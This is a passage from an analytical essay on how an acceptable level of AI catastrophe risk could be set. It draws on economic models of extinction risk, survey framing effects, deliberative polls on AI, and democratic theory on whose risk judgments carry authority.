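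Some frameworks include numbers, but these usually describe how a model behaves in tests. In August 2025 xAI set a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 requests for certain dangerous information. This resembles an acceptable-risk level, but it does not measure how likely anyone is to be harmed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The rate also depends on which test questions the company chooses, so it could fall without the model becoming any safer in use.

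Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capability is a source of risk, not the risk itself. To estimate the risk, an analyst also has to consider who might use the model, which targets they would choose and which steps lead to the harm, and can then assign probabilities to those steps. Touzet and colleagues compared five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine such probabilities with fixed requirements that must hold whatever the odds. An aircraft designer, for example, may not rely on a single component whose failure would be catastrophic, however reliable it is. Fixed requirements are hard to apply to AI because developers cannot yet explain in detail why their models behave as they do.

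The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, justify them, and add a safety margin. For dangers such as chemical weapons and loss of control, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. Probability estimates are optional. The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. European officials can challenge that judgment, but the code sets no numerical limit to compare it with.

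Under the code, the developer proposes the acceptable level of risk and also makes the first assessment of whether its own model meets it. The US nuclear goals, by contrast, came from a public commission that did not sell reactors. Touzet and colleagues outline an alternative in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with a limit that society has set in advance. They deliberately leave that limit to policymakers because they consider it a subjective question that calls for democratic deliberation. Their proposal would make the procedure more rigorous, but someone would still have to set the limit, and surveys do not reliably provide one.

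### Can economists calculate the limit?

Economists can try to derive a limit from assumptions about what people value. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time and keep what it has gained. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

*g* ≥ *δ* × *v*

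where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at 6 for Americans today, based on a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of about $40,000. As people become richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. Society should stop when it reaches 10%/1% = 10.

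How much risk society should accept depends on how quickly *v* gets there. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient of 1, *v* equals 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when people are *e*⁴ ≈ 55 times richer, after 40 years, and the total risk over that time is

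1 − *e*^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

With a coefficient of 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. That takes four and a half years, for a total risk of 4%. The first four results in the table below are Jones's, and the last two apply his formula to other values of life.

| Risk aversion | Yearly risk | Value of a year of life today | Total risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
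| 1 | 1% | 6 | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 6 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 6 | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 12 | 0 |

In the fourth row, doubling the yearly risk reduces the acceptable total risk to zero. Jones's planner has the same values as before, but the AI's benefits no longer justify its risk. A regulator who took the first row's 33% as society's limit would approve the more dangerous AI for 20 years, even though the planner would never switch it on. The last two rows show how much the acceptable risk depends on the value of life. Economists estimate that value from the extra pay in dangerous jobs and from surveys of what people would pay for safety, so their calculations have the same problems as the preferences they are based on.

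Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner do a similar calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)*, with a risk that everyone dies immediately and a benefit that continues indefinitely. If AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, a planner who discounts the future by 3% a year and has a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 45% risk of extinction. The limit falls to 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and to about 0.001% at 2. At 0.7 she would accept any risk short of certainty. Growiec and Prettner favour values above 1, which fit most of the evidence on individuals, and therefore conclude that almost no risk is tolerable. Their text gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, apparently because a percent sign was added to the decimal 0.0028.

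Their results also depend on how they measure consumption. They express it as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their published figures can be reproduced by setting today's level at about 47,000 times that minimum. That would be about right for annual consumption if a person could survive on a dollar a year. With a risk aversion of 2, people at that level already have 99.998% of the well-being that consumption can give them, so AI can add almost nothing. The same formula gives much higher risk limits if people today consume 50 times the minimum, which is roughly the ratio Jones gives between American living standards and those of the poorest countries.

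| Risk aversion | Limit if consumption is 47,000 times the minimum | Limit if it is 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The strictest limit rises almost a thousandfold, and the conclusion that society should tolerate almost no risk becomes much weaker. Economists who use a formula avoid the effects of a questionnaire's wording, but their choice of units can matter as much as it does in a survey. The advantage of a formula is that a critic can find the assumption and change it.

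The type of benefit matters as well. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) points out that even a cautious planner, with a risk aversion of 3, would accept a 25% risk if AI halved the death rate from other causes. Longer lives don't lose their value as quickly as more possessions. A simplified calculation gives the same figure. If a person has a yearly chance *m* of dying and discounts the future at a rate *r*, her remaining life is worth an amount proportional to 1/(*r* + *m*). She breaks even on halving *m* at a risk of

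*p* = (*m*/2) / (*r* + *m*)

which is 25% when both rates are 1%. It is 50% if she doesn't discount the future and 12.5% if she discounts it by 3% a year.

This reasoning treats death from AI like death from cancer, so that only each person's total risk of dying counts. Growiec and Prettner doubt that they are equivalent, because people who die one at a time leave others who can have children. A person might therefore accept a risk to her own life but refuse the same odds for humanity. Economists cannot settle this disagreement with better data on wages or growth, because it is about what makes extinction bad.

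Advice on spending is less sensitive to these assumptions than the limits are. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income for the average American. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if he gives no weight to future generations. Growiec and Prettner also find that a planner who would accept a large risk would still pay a lot to reduce it. A government could act on that advice without deciding whether the acceptable risk is 33% or 0.001%, though it would need evidence that the money would make AI safer.

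## Can better methods of asking produce answers worth relying on?

Economists and regulators still need somebody's judgment about what is worth risking, so it matters whether researchers can obtain it more carefully than an ordinary survey does. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, proposed a method for environmental damage. A US federal court had ruled in 1989 that surveys of what people say they would pay to protect nature deserved the same standing as evidence from what they do. Gregory and colleagues believed people cared a great deal about lakes and forests but had never put a dollar value on them, even privately.

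In a 1979 experiment, people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society and said how many times as serious each death was. The standard loss was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, so the second group's multiples should have been about 100 times higher, but the two groups gave almost the same multiples. On average, people rated a death from alcohol 0.91 times as serious as the $1 million loss and 0.89 times as serious as the $10,000 loss, which values it at $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. Yet the groups agreed closely on which deaths were worse, with a correlation of 0.94. A survey that asked how many times safer AI should be than some familiar danger might also get multiples that barely depend on the danger chosen.

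If people form a value while they answer, the researcher can't avoid influencing it. Gregory and colleagues concluded that researchers should work like architects, helping people build a value and recording how it was built, rather than like archaeologists searching for a hidden one.

### Building an answer openly

Their method comes from decision analysis, which breaks a hard choice into smaller judgments. It has four steps:

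1. List what matters. Technical experts describe the likely consequences, and the people affected say which of them they care about. The analyst might meet three to ten groups of three to seven people each, chosen to cover a wide range of opinion.
2. Score and weigh. Participants rate each consequence from 0 to 100 between its lowest and highest likely levels, such as no dead fish on a beach and the most that a spill could leave there. They then say how much each of these ranges matters compared with the others.
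3. Add up the weighted scores, and convert the total into dollars if a court needs a dollar figure.
4. Change the scores and weights to see which of them affect the total most.

The analyst checks the answers for consistency throughout. If a participant says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, she should also say that A matters eight times as much as C. Participants don't have to understand the chemistry of a spill, because experts supply the facts and participants supply only the values.

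An interviewer could adapt the method to AI risk. Suppose a panel is considering an advanced AI system that would run for 50 years (all numbers in this example are invented). The panel members care about medical progress, incomes and avoiding a catastrophe, which the interviewer defines as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Experts tell them the system would bring cures ten years sooner and raise incomes by a fifth.

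One member, a nurse, gives the medical gain 10 points and the income gain 5. She says that a 1% risk of catastrophe would be four times as bad as losing the medical gain, which makes it worth −40 points. She also agrees that it would be eight times as bad as losing the income gain, so she passes the consistency check. If the harm is proportional to the probability, the system's benefits outweigh a risk of *p* percentage points as long as

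40 × *p* < 10 + 5

which gives her a limit of 0.375% over the 50 years.

The interviewer then asks for the limit directly, using two units and two reference points:

| | The system is off. What is the highest risk at which she would start it? | The system is running. What is the highest risk at which she would keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage over 50 years | 0.5% | 2% |
| Odds per year | 1 in 100,000 (0.05% over 50 years) | 1 in 20,000 (0.25% over 50 years) |

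The nurse's highest answer is 40 times her lowest. The interviewer shows her all four in the same units and asks which differences she wants to defend. She can't think of a reason for odds to lead to a stricter limit than percentages. She can defend being more lenient towards a system that is already running, because switching it off would put people out of work. Job losses matter, so the interviewer adds them to the list of considerations and asks her to set them aside for now. She settles on 0.15%, or about 1 in 33,000 a year.

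This limit contradicts her earlier weights. If 15 points of benefit justify only a 0.15% risk, then a 1% risk must be worth −100 points, which is ten times the medical gain rather than the four times she gave earlier. She has to change either the weight or the limit, and after thinking about what a 1% chance of mass death would mean for her children, she changes the weight. The interviewer can then vary the facts. If experts halve their estimate of both benefits, her limit falls to 0.075%, although her values haven't changed.

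The nurse could just as reasonably have kept the weight and raised her limit to 0.375%, so the session does not show that 0.15% was her real limit all along. Gregory and colleagues concede that every method, including theirs, affects the values it elicits. They defend their method on the grounds that anyone can read the record and see what the participant considered, which is impossible with a single number from a survey.

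A participant may also revise her answer just to satisfy the interviewer. In the 1971 gambling study, most of the students the experimenter challenged changed an answer. An interviewer on AI risk should at least allow the nurse to keep two limits or give a range.

The list of objectives can change the answer too. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave an objective more total weight when the researchers divided it into parts. If the panel had rated cures for cancer, heart disease and dementia separately, the nurse might have given medicine more than 10 points and had a higher limit. An AI company or a safety campaign could each shift the result in the direction it prefers by choosing which objectives to divide. An analyst can test for this effect by giving different lists to different groups.

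The method also takes a lot of time with each participant, so Gregory and colleagues expected fewer than 100 people to take part. That is too few to show what a country thinks, though they suggested surveying a larger sample on the judgments that most affect the total. They warned that some people find it repugnant to put numbers on such values, and that groups with extreme positions might refuse to participate. As far as they knew, nobody had yet used the method to put a dollar value on nature, so their article argues for the method without testing it.

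### Pictures of small probabilities

Researchers have also tested several cheaper remedies. People will pay hardly any more for a large reduction in a small risk than for a much smaller reduction, possibly because they can't picture the difference. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, asked four separate groups what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Three of the groups each saw a different visual aid, and the fourth saw none. The size of the reduction affected the amounts given by all three groups with aids, but not by the group without one. The amounts were consistent with twice the reduction being worth twice the money when the aid was an array of 25,000 dots or a logarithmic scale, on which each step represents a tenfold change in risk, but not when it was an ordinary linear scale.

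A linear scale leaves hardly any room for small risks. If 10 centimetres represent the range from 0% to 1%, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is only a millimetre from zero, and one in a million is a hundredth of a millimetre. A logarithmic scale gives the step from one in a million to 1 in 100,000 as much space as the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In a display of 25,000 dots, people can see that a risk of 1 in 5,000 fills five dots and 2 in 5,000 fills ten.

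Other tests of pictures have been less encouraging. A survey on deaths from cardiac arrest outside hospital also used an array of dots, along with an analogy to communities of different sizes. Neither aid led people to pay more for a larger reduction in risk, and with the dots they paid less for it. The rows of human figures in the Spanish medical experiment did not remove the effect of the format either. So a survey designer has to test a picture on the question at hand rather than assume it will work.

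A picture would also have to cover the right range. An array of 25,000 dots can't show a risk below 1 in 25,000, so someone who thinks the limit for an AI catastrophe should be one in a million would need 40 such arrays with a single dark dot among them. A logarithmic scale can easily cover that range, but someone has to choose its endpoints, and respondents might simply pick the middle. That would be 1 in 100 on a scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 100,000 on a scale from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. Corso and colleagues tested whether payments rose in proportion to the reduction in risk, but a person drawn to the middle of any scale could still pass that test.

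### Practice

If people discover what they prefer through practice, as Charles Plott argued, then practice should remove the inconsistencies. The professional dealers who readily swapped items in John List's experiment fit this prediction. In 2004 List reported a similar experiment in which sports card traders could trade mugs and chocolate bars. Only the most experienced traders, who made 11 or more trades a month, were less attached to what they had been given. This suggests that willingness to trade carries over to other goods but takes a lot of practice to develop.

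Frequent traders might have been less attached to their possessions from the start and become traders for that reason. To address this, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave participants market experience instead of comparing people who already had different amounts of it. He concluded that experience alone can eliminate an important anomaly of this kind.

Nobody can practise with a real risk of extinction, but a researcher could build a game in which players choose each round between a safe income and a larger one with a 1% chance of losing everything. The game might wrongly teach them that the risk is worth taking, because most players who took it for 50 rounds would never see the disaster (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%). In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learn about a gamble by trying it, rather than by reading the probabilities, tend to choose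 as if rare events were less likely than they are. Practice would probably make acceptable-risk levels higher, and perhaps steadier, without giving players any better reason for them.

### Hearing the other side

In public debate, unlike in most experiments, people usually hear an issue described in more than one way. In 2004, the political scientist James Druckman tested whether this protects them from framing effects. Some participants read one version of the disease problem and similar decisions alone, while others also read the opposite version or discussed the problem in small groups. Framing effects were strong in the first group but much weaker, and often absent, among people who had also read the opposite version or talked to others who had. Discussion reduced the effects less when everyone in the group had read the same version.

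These results suggest that the protection comes more from the competing description than from thinking harder. Telling philosophers to imagine other descriptions did not protect them, so reading one seems to help more. A survey on AI could easily include competing descriptions by telling everyone that a 1% risk of catastrophe means 10 cases in 1,000 and a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Discussion can also make answers less stable. In 2000, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman reported on a study of over 3,000 citizens in more than 500 mock juries. Each juror privately decided how severely to punish a company for harming someone, and the jury then had to agree. In 27% of the juries that set a dollar amount, the award equalled or exceeded the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. Deliberation made the awards higher on average and even less predictable than individual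 jurors' figures. The researchers thought arguments for a large award were more persuasive than arguments for a small one.

In a group discussing acceptable risk, it may similarly be easier to argue for a stricter limit than a looser one. "Would you bet your children's lives on it?" is hard to answer in a room full of strangers, and nobody has an equally quick reply in favour of 0.5% over 0.05%. If so, groups would tend to agree on lower limits than their members had named beforehand, even if the arguments for lower limits were no better.

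People who disagree about an issue can also write the question together. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a survey about a Californian bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. AIPI, an advocacy group whose earlier polls had drawn criticism, agreed on the wording with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. Supporters of the bill outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1. The joint wording makes this result harder to dismiss as the product of a slanted question. But the question could still contain a cue that neither AIPI nor Ball noticed, and they would have learned more if each had written a version and each version had gone to half the sample.

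### Deliberative forums on AI

A deliberative poll combines several of these remedies. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing on the arguments for each side, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. James Fishkin, who developed the method, directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several such polls on AI.

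In 2023 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a deliberation on chatbots with about 1,500 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Some opinions changed substantially (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). At the start, people who did not use AI were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. Gaps like this generally narrowed because both groups moved towards each other. They may have moved because they heard good arguments from people unlike themselves, but they had also all read the same briefing, which could also have drawn the groups together.

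Two polls followed in the autumn of 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The lab compared them with national and Colorado control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not deliberate. Without control groups, the lab could mistake a change in opinion caused by a scandal in the news for an effect of deliberation. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls is about nine percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado, so the Colorado comparison can reveal only very large effects.

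The other poll, in November 2025, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part, and that the lab's partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. During the discussions they became open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. This is further evidence that people accept options rather than risks, since a safeguard changes the option. The lab planned a larger forum for 2026.

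Citizens' assemblies usually last longer and write their own recommendations. In early 2024, for instance, 60 randomly chosen residents of Belgium met over three weekends to advise the European Union on AI. Because an assembly words its own conclusions, it depends less on an organiser's questionnaire, but outsiders have no standard question they could reword to test the result.

None of these forums set out to determine an acceptable probability of catastrophe, and none appears to have published a test of whether rewording the questions changes its results. The November forum could easily have added such a test at the end by asking half of the participants about risk in percentages and the other half in odds. With about 250 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly nine points, small enough to detect an effect as large as those in many framing experiments.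 If the two halves still differed as much as people who had never deliberated, discussion would have improved their understanding of AI without making their answers about risk any more reliable.

### Are briefing papers just bigger frames?

The organisers of a deliberative poll write the briefing, choose the experts and decide what people will discuss. These choices frame the issue as the wording of a survey question does, but over days rather than in one sentence, and participants may trust the organisers more than they would trust a pollster. Companies were partners in the November forum, where participants discussed how developers should build and use AI agents. That topic can make it seem settled that developers will build them. Participants who preferred no agents at all could say so, but nothing in the programme encouraged them to.

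Organisers reply that they have people with different interests check the materials. For the November forum, academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy, and some joined the expert panels. Druckman's results support this reply because they suggest that competing descriptions weaken each other's influence. However, reviewers can balance only the arguments they think of, and a balanced briefing could still mislead readers. If it gives equal space to a 0.01% estimate of extinction risk and a 10% estimate, readers might settle somewhere in between, whatever the evidence for each.

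Another reply is that participants could not have been given a neutral presentation. Answers to a bare survey question also depend on a frame, made up of the question's wording and whatever the respondent happened to read that morning, and no one can inspect that frame afterwards. A critic can at least read a briefing paper and object to a sentence in it. Gregory and colleagues defend their own method in much the same way. This defence justifies preferring a forum to a quick poll, but it doesn't show how much the forum's result depended on the briefing.

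Facilitators are harder to inspect than documents. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* considers replacing them with an automated, AI-assisted moderator, mainly so that many more people could take part. An automated moderator would apply the same rules to every group, and researchers could study those rules. But if 50 human facilitators each nudged their group slightly, some would push towards caution and others away from it, and much of the effect would cancel out. An automated moderator with a slight slant would push all 50 groups in the same direction, and adding more groups would not reduce the error.

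Organisers could measure how much the briefing and the facilitator influence a group's answers by assigning both at random. Some groups would get an accurate briefing that begins with the benefits of AI, and others would get an accurate briefing that begins with its dangers. If the groups reached similar limits, the objection would be much weaker. Organisers would need many groups, because people who talk to one another influence one another's answers, so 12 groups of ten provide much less information than 120 people answering separately.

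### More consistent, or better?

Most of these remedies aim at consistency, but people can become more consistent without judging any better. In 2003 Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir reported framing experiments with people who differed in how much they enjoy thinking. When participants saw both versions of a problem, those who enjoyed thinking gave more consistent answers, but the first version swayed them as much as it swayed everyone else. They seem to have noticed that the two versions were connected and kept to an answer that the first wording had shaped. An interviewer who shows a participant all her answers side by side, as in the nurse's session, may get the same kind of consistency.

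Some people give consistent answers because they ignore the question. A respondent who says 0.1% whatever the units, the reference point or the benefit will pass every test of wording, but she would also accept a 0.1% risk of catastrophe for a benefit as small as slightly better video games. To test whether a method improves answers, researchers therefore have to vary things that should matter as well as things that shouldn't. With a good method, people's limits would stay the same when "1 in 100" becomes "10 in 1,000", rise when the benefit grows, and fall when a safer alternative appears. Corso and colleagues looked for answers that change when they should, while most framing experiments test only whether answers stay the same.

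Even answers that pass both kinds of test can depend on an arbitrary starting point. The nurse's final limit was exactly proportional to the benefits, but it would also have been if she had started with a weight ten times higher. Researchers could check for this by running the whole procedure with two randomly chosen groups, asking one first about a 10% risk and the other first about a risk of 1 in 100,000. If both groups finished near 0.15%, the procedure would have brought out something the participants shared. If one finished near 1% and the other near 0.01%, a regulator would have two answers that differed by a factor of 100, even though each had consistent weights and a full record of its reasons.

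## Does instability undermine the authority of lay answers?

If two careful procedures produce different limits, a regulator who wants to follow the public's judgment has to know which one reflects that judgment. Political scientists faced this problem in ordinary opinion polls long before anyone asked the public about AI.

### Is there a public preference to obey?

In the mid-1980s, the General Social Survey asked Americans whether the country was spending too little on various programmes. Only 20% to 25% said so about "welfare", but 63% to 65% said so about "assistance to the poor". Bartels (2003), in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, concludes from results like these that citizens have attitudes, which are real values or feelings such as sympathy for the poor, but not preferences, which would require a complete and consistent ranking of policies. People bring several attitudes to any question,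 and the wording affects which ones come to mind. If equivalent questions produce opposite majorities, there is no single public preference for a government to obey. He made the same case at greater length that year in a chapter called "Democracy with Attitudes".

The wording of a question can also affect real votes. In 1997 Houston held a referendum on its affirmative action programmes. The original wording would have asked voters whether to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment", and polls suggested they would say yes. The city council instead asked whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, and 55% said no. Either wording would have had the same legal effect.

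Sometimes one way of asking seems better than another. In 1950 only 36% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers asked beforehand whether Russia should admit American reporters. Bartels suspects that most people would trust the second result more, because it takes account of fairness, which respondents themselves thought relevant. But other considerations are relevant too, and no survey can raise them all. Nor can anyone pick the best way of asking by checking which one most accurately reflects the public's preference, because that preference may not exist. Bartels thinks defenders of democracy need a moral argument for asking one way rather than another. A regulator choosing between percentages and odds would need one too.

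Critics of the public often go further and treat framing effects as evidence of incompetence. Druckman (2001) traces this to the common assumptions that such effects show people relying on arbitrary information and that elites use framing to manipulate them. The question about reporters doesn't fit the first assumption, because fairness is hardly arbitrary. Another of Bartels's examples fits it much better. In the 1970s, nearly half of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it.

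Bartels warns against generalising too freely from his examples, which don't show that answers always shift this much. Large majorities have favoured safety over speed or competition in several differently worded polls on AI. The public can also rule out some risks without having a precise limit in mind. If its stated limit moves between 0.1% and 1% depending on the wording, a 10% risk exceeds it either way.

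If democratic theorists can't find their moral argument, Bartels falls back on what the political scientist William Riker called an intermittent and sometimes random popular veto. Voters don't direct policy, but they can remove leaders whose results they dislike. This is a poor safeguard against an AI catastrophe because voters can't remove a government after human extinction. They would have to act beforehand on a forecast, and its wording would again affect their judgment.

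The political theorist Lisa Disch accepts much of the same psychology but draws a more hopeful conclusion. She argued in 2011 that representation always helps to form what people want. Parties, campaigners and officials tell people which issues matter and what the choices are, and people work out their preferences in response. On this view, there is no public will before politics for a poll to measure or a government to betray. Disch therefore judges representation by whether it invites objections and responds to them, a quality she calls reflexivity.

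Most respondents to one American poll in September 2026 had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Bartels's argument makes it hard to say what those people wanted independently of the news. Disch would ask whether opponents of a slowdown were also heard, rather than treat the news as contaminating the answers. Her test helps to distinguish public debate from manipulation by a company that can outspend everybody else. But it can't determine a specific risk limit, because two equally open debates might end with limits of 0.1% and 1%, and both would pass the test.

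### Values or blunders?

Bartels asks whether the public has a preference at all. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that democratic governments should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. People tend to fear dangers that are easy to picture and to neglect others that are more serious. *Misfearing* (Sunstein, 2006) attributes both errors to bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to process information. Sunstein would give much of the power to regulate risk to experts who are insulated from politics and compare the costs and benefits of each rule.

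In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues reply that many of these fears express values. They describe cultural cognition, a tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's idea of a good society. Someone who admires private enterprise may see little danger in a factory's emissions, while someone who blames industry for inequality sees a lot. An expert who dismisses the second person's fear may be correcting an error, but he is also setting aside her view of how society should work. Kahan and colleagues give a backhanded defence of Sunstein's programme, which is that cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from divisive fights over whose culture it endorses.

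A 2017 experiment by Kahan and other researchers makes it harder to blame such beliefs on careless thinking. Some participants had to work out from a table of numbers whether a skin cream worked, and those who were good with numbers did better. Others saw similar numbers about gun control and crime, and for them being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. So asking people to think harder about a contested risk may not make their answers more accurate or reduce their disagreement.

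Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, as when people pick up beliefs from those around them. He agreed that officials should not neglect people's values, but thought they could ignore errors of fact without being undemocratic. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, maintained that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions, and that cultural worldviews pervade expert assessments as well. But they conceded that a democracy need not respect every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken. Ten years later, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* acknowledged that most decision scientists had come to share Sunstein's interpretation.

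Both sides were arguing mainly about risk estimates. An acceptable-risk level is closer to a value, so Sunstein's principle might seem to protect it. Suppose a man thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and would accept 1%. If experts could show that the true figure was 2%, Sunstein would correct the estimate but keep the man's 1% limit, and AI would still be too risky by that standard. But forecasters disagree so widely about AI that nobody can yet prove the 20% estimate wrong.

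Some shifts in the limit itself reflect neither values nor blunders in Sunstein's sense. The Spanish students who accepted less danger when they saw it per 1,000 patients had no false belief for an expert to correct, and no worldview favours a denominator of 1,000. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't avoid the problem, because economists often ask people what they would pay for safety, and those answers barely respond to the size of the risk.

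### Authority without consistency

Sunstein and Kahan both check whether a value supports an answer. The economist Robert Sugden thinks an adult's choice needs no such support. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he defends consumer sovereignty without assuming that consumers have coherent preferences. His criterion is roughly that people should be able to get what they want and are willing to pay for, whatever their reasons. In his model, traders compete to profit from inconsistent consumers, and the resulting market still satisfies the criterion. The experimenter in the 1971 gambling study could take 300 points from a student because the student had nobody else to trade with. Rival traders would have offered better prices until most of that profit was gone.

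Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* describes a sovereign as someone who expresses her will and is obeyed, rather than someone who reports a preference for an observer to weigh. Its "responsible agent" regards whatever she will want in the future as her own preferences, even if she can't predict them and wouldn't choose them now. If such a person accepts a risk on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, she has changed her instructions, and nobody may overrule her just because the two don't match.

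Sugden writes mainly about markets, where each person can have something different. A shopper can buy wine one week and refuse it the next, and her neighbour can drink beer. An AI catastrophe would affect both of them, whichever risk they had chosen. No seller can offer a 1% risk of extinction to the half of Australians who didn't refuse it and no risk to the other half. A regulator also can't follow two conflicting instructions about the same AI system, even if both come from one person.

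The part of Sugden's argument that still applies outside the market is his claim that people don't have to be consistent to have the right to decide. Elections already work this way, since no country takes the vote away from people who contradict themselves in opinion polls. But elections also have rules for turning votes into a decision, and a survey about acceptable risk has none until somebody decides which question counts.

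### If experts shift as well

Physicians, forensic psychologists and serving politicians also give different answers when a question is worded differently. Defenders of the public can therefore argue that if this disqualifies lay people from judging what risk is acceptable, it disqualifies experts too, and that anyone who still trusts experts needs another reason to exclude the public.

The instability of experts' answers does not show that the public's authority is intact, because it does not make lay answers reliable. The argument also applies only to value judgments. An AI researcher who is as easily swayed as a truck driver about how much risk to accept may still know far more about how an AI system could fail.

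If no public body sets a limit on the risk from AI, developers set one in practice each time they decide what to release. Their idea of an acceptable risk is presumably as constructed as anyone else's. A sceptic who concludes that nobody's stated limit has any authority would therefore have to explain why the developers' limit should prevail just because they act first.

Authority could also rest on who bears the risk. A patient has the right to refuse an operation because her life is at stake, even though her answer might change if the surgeon quoted survival rates instead of death rates. The surgeon doesn't gain that right by being more consistent. This is the best reason to keep lay people in charge of risk limits, since it doesn't depend on how well they answer questions.

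AI developers might object that they and their families would die in an extinction too. But they don't share the benefits equally with everyone else. Suppose a person accepts a risk *p* as long as her benefit *B* outweighs the expected harm, where *L* is how bad the catastrophe would be for her:

*B* > *p* × *L*

Her limit is then *B*/*L*. An executive who values survival exactly as she does but gains ten times as much from AI has a limit ten times higher. Neither has made a mistake, but the executive's limit doesn't show how much risk she should have to accept.

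Exposure to the risk is an awkward basis for a survey's authority, though. Children, future generations and people in other countries would also bear the risk of extinction, and 933 Australians can't consent for them. Giving every exposed person a veto wouldn't work either. Delaying AI also endangers people, such as those with diseases it might have helped to cure, and if they had a veto too, every option could be blocked. People at risk have a strong claim to a say, but their answers still need to be meaningful, and there still has to be a way to combine them.

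### Keeping what holds under every wording

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, whose final version appeared in a journal in 2009, suggest a partial remedy. They would respect a person's choices where they agree and live with the ambiguity where they conflict. They describe each choice by the set of options *X* and an "ancillary condition" *d*, which is something that may affect the choice but that a planner should not count as relevant. Examples include an anchor, a default, or the way somebody presents the options. Option *x* is then unambiguously better than *y* if

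the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever *X* and *d* are

When a person sometimes chooses *x* and sometimes *y*, the rule does not rank the two. Any rule that ranked more options would sometimes imply that one of her choices was a mistake.

The rule also protects a planner from the money pump. Suppose *a* were unambiguously better than *b*, *b* than *c*, and *c* than *a*. If the person had all three options, she could not choose any of them, because a better one would always be available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something, so the ranking can't be circular, however erratic her choices are.

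The nurse in the invented interview about an AI system would start the system at a risk of up to 0.5% when asked in percentages, but only up to 0.05% when asked in odds. If units are an ancillary condition, she unambiguously accepts risks below 0.05% and refuses those above 0.5%, but her answers give no guidance in between. A planner can use the two outer ranges without deciding which answer was her true limit.

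The nurse also accepted a higher risk, up to 2%, if the system was already running. To decide whether such a condition is ancillary, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether it keeps its meaning when a planner makes the choice for her. A car's colour does, for example, because a red car is red whoever picks it. Her reason was that switching the system off would eliminate jobs, which would happen whoever made the decision. The difference is therefore part of the options themselves, and the planner should keep separate limits for starting the system and for keeping it on.

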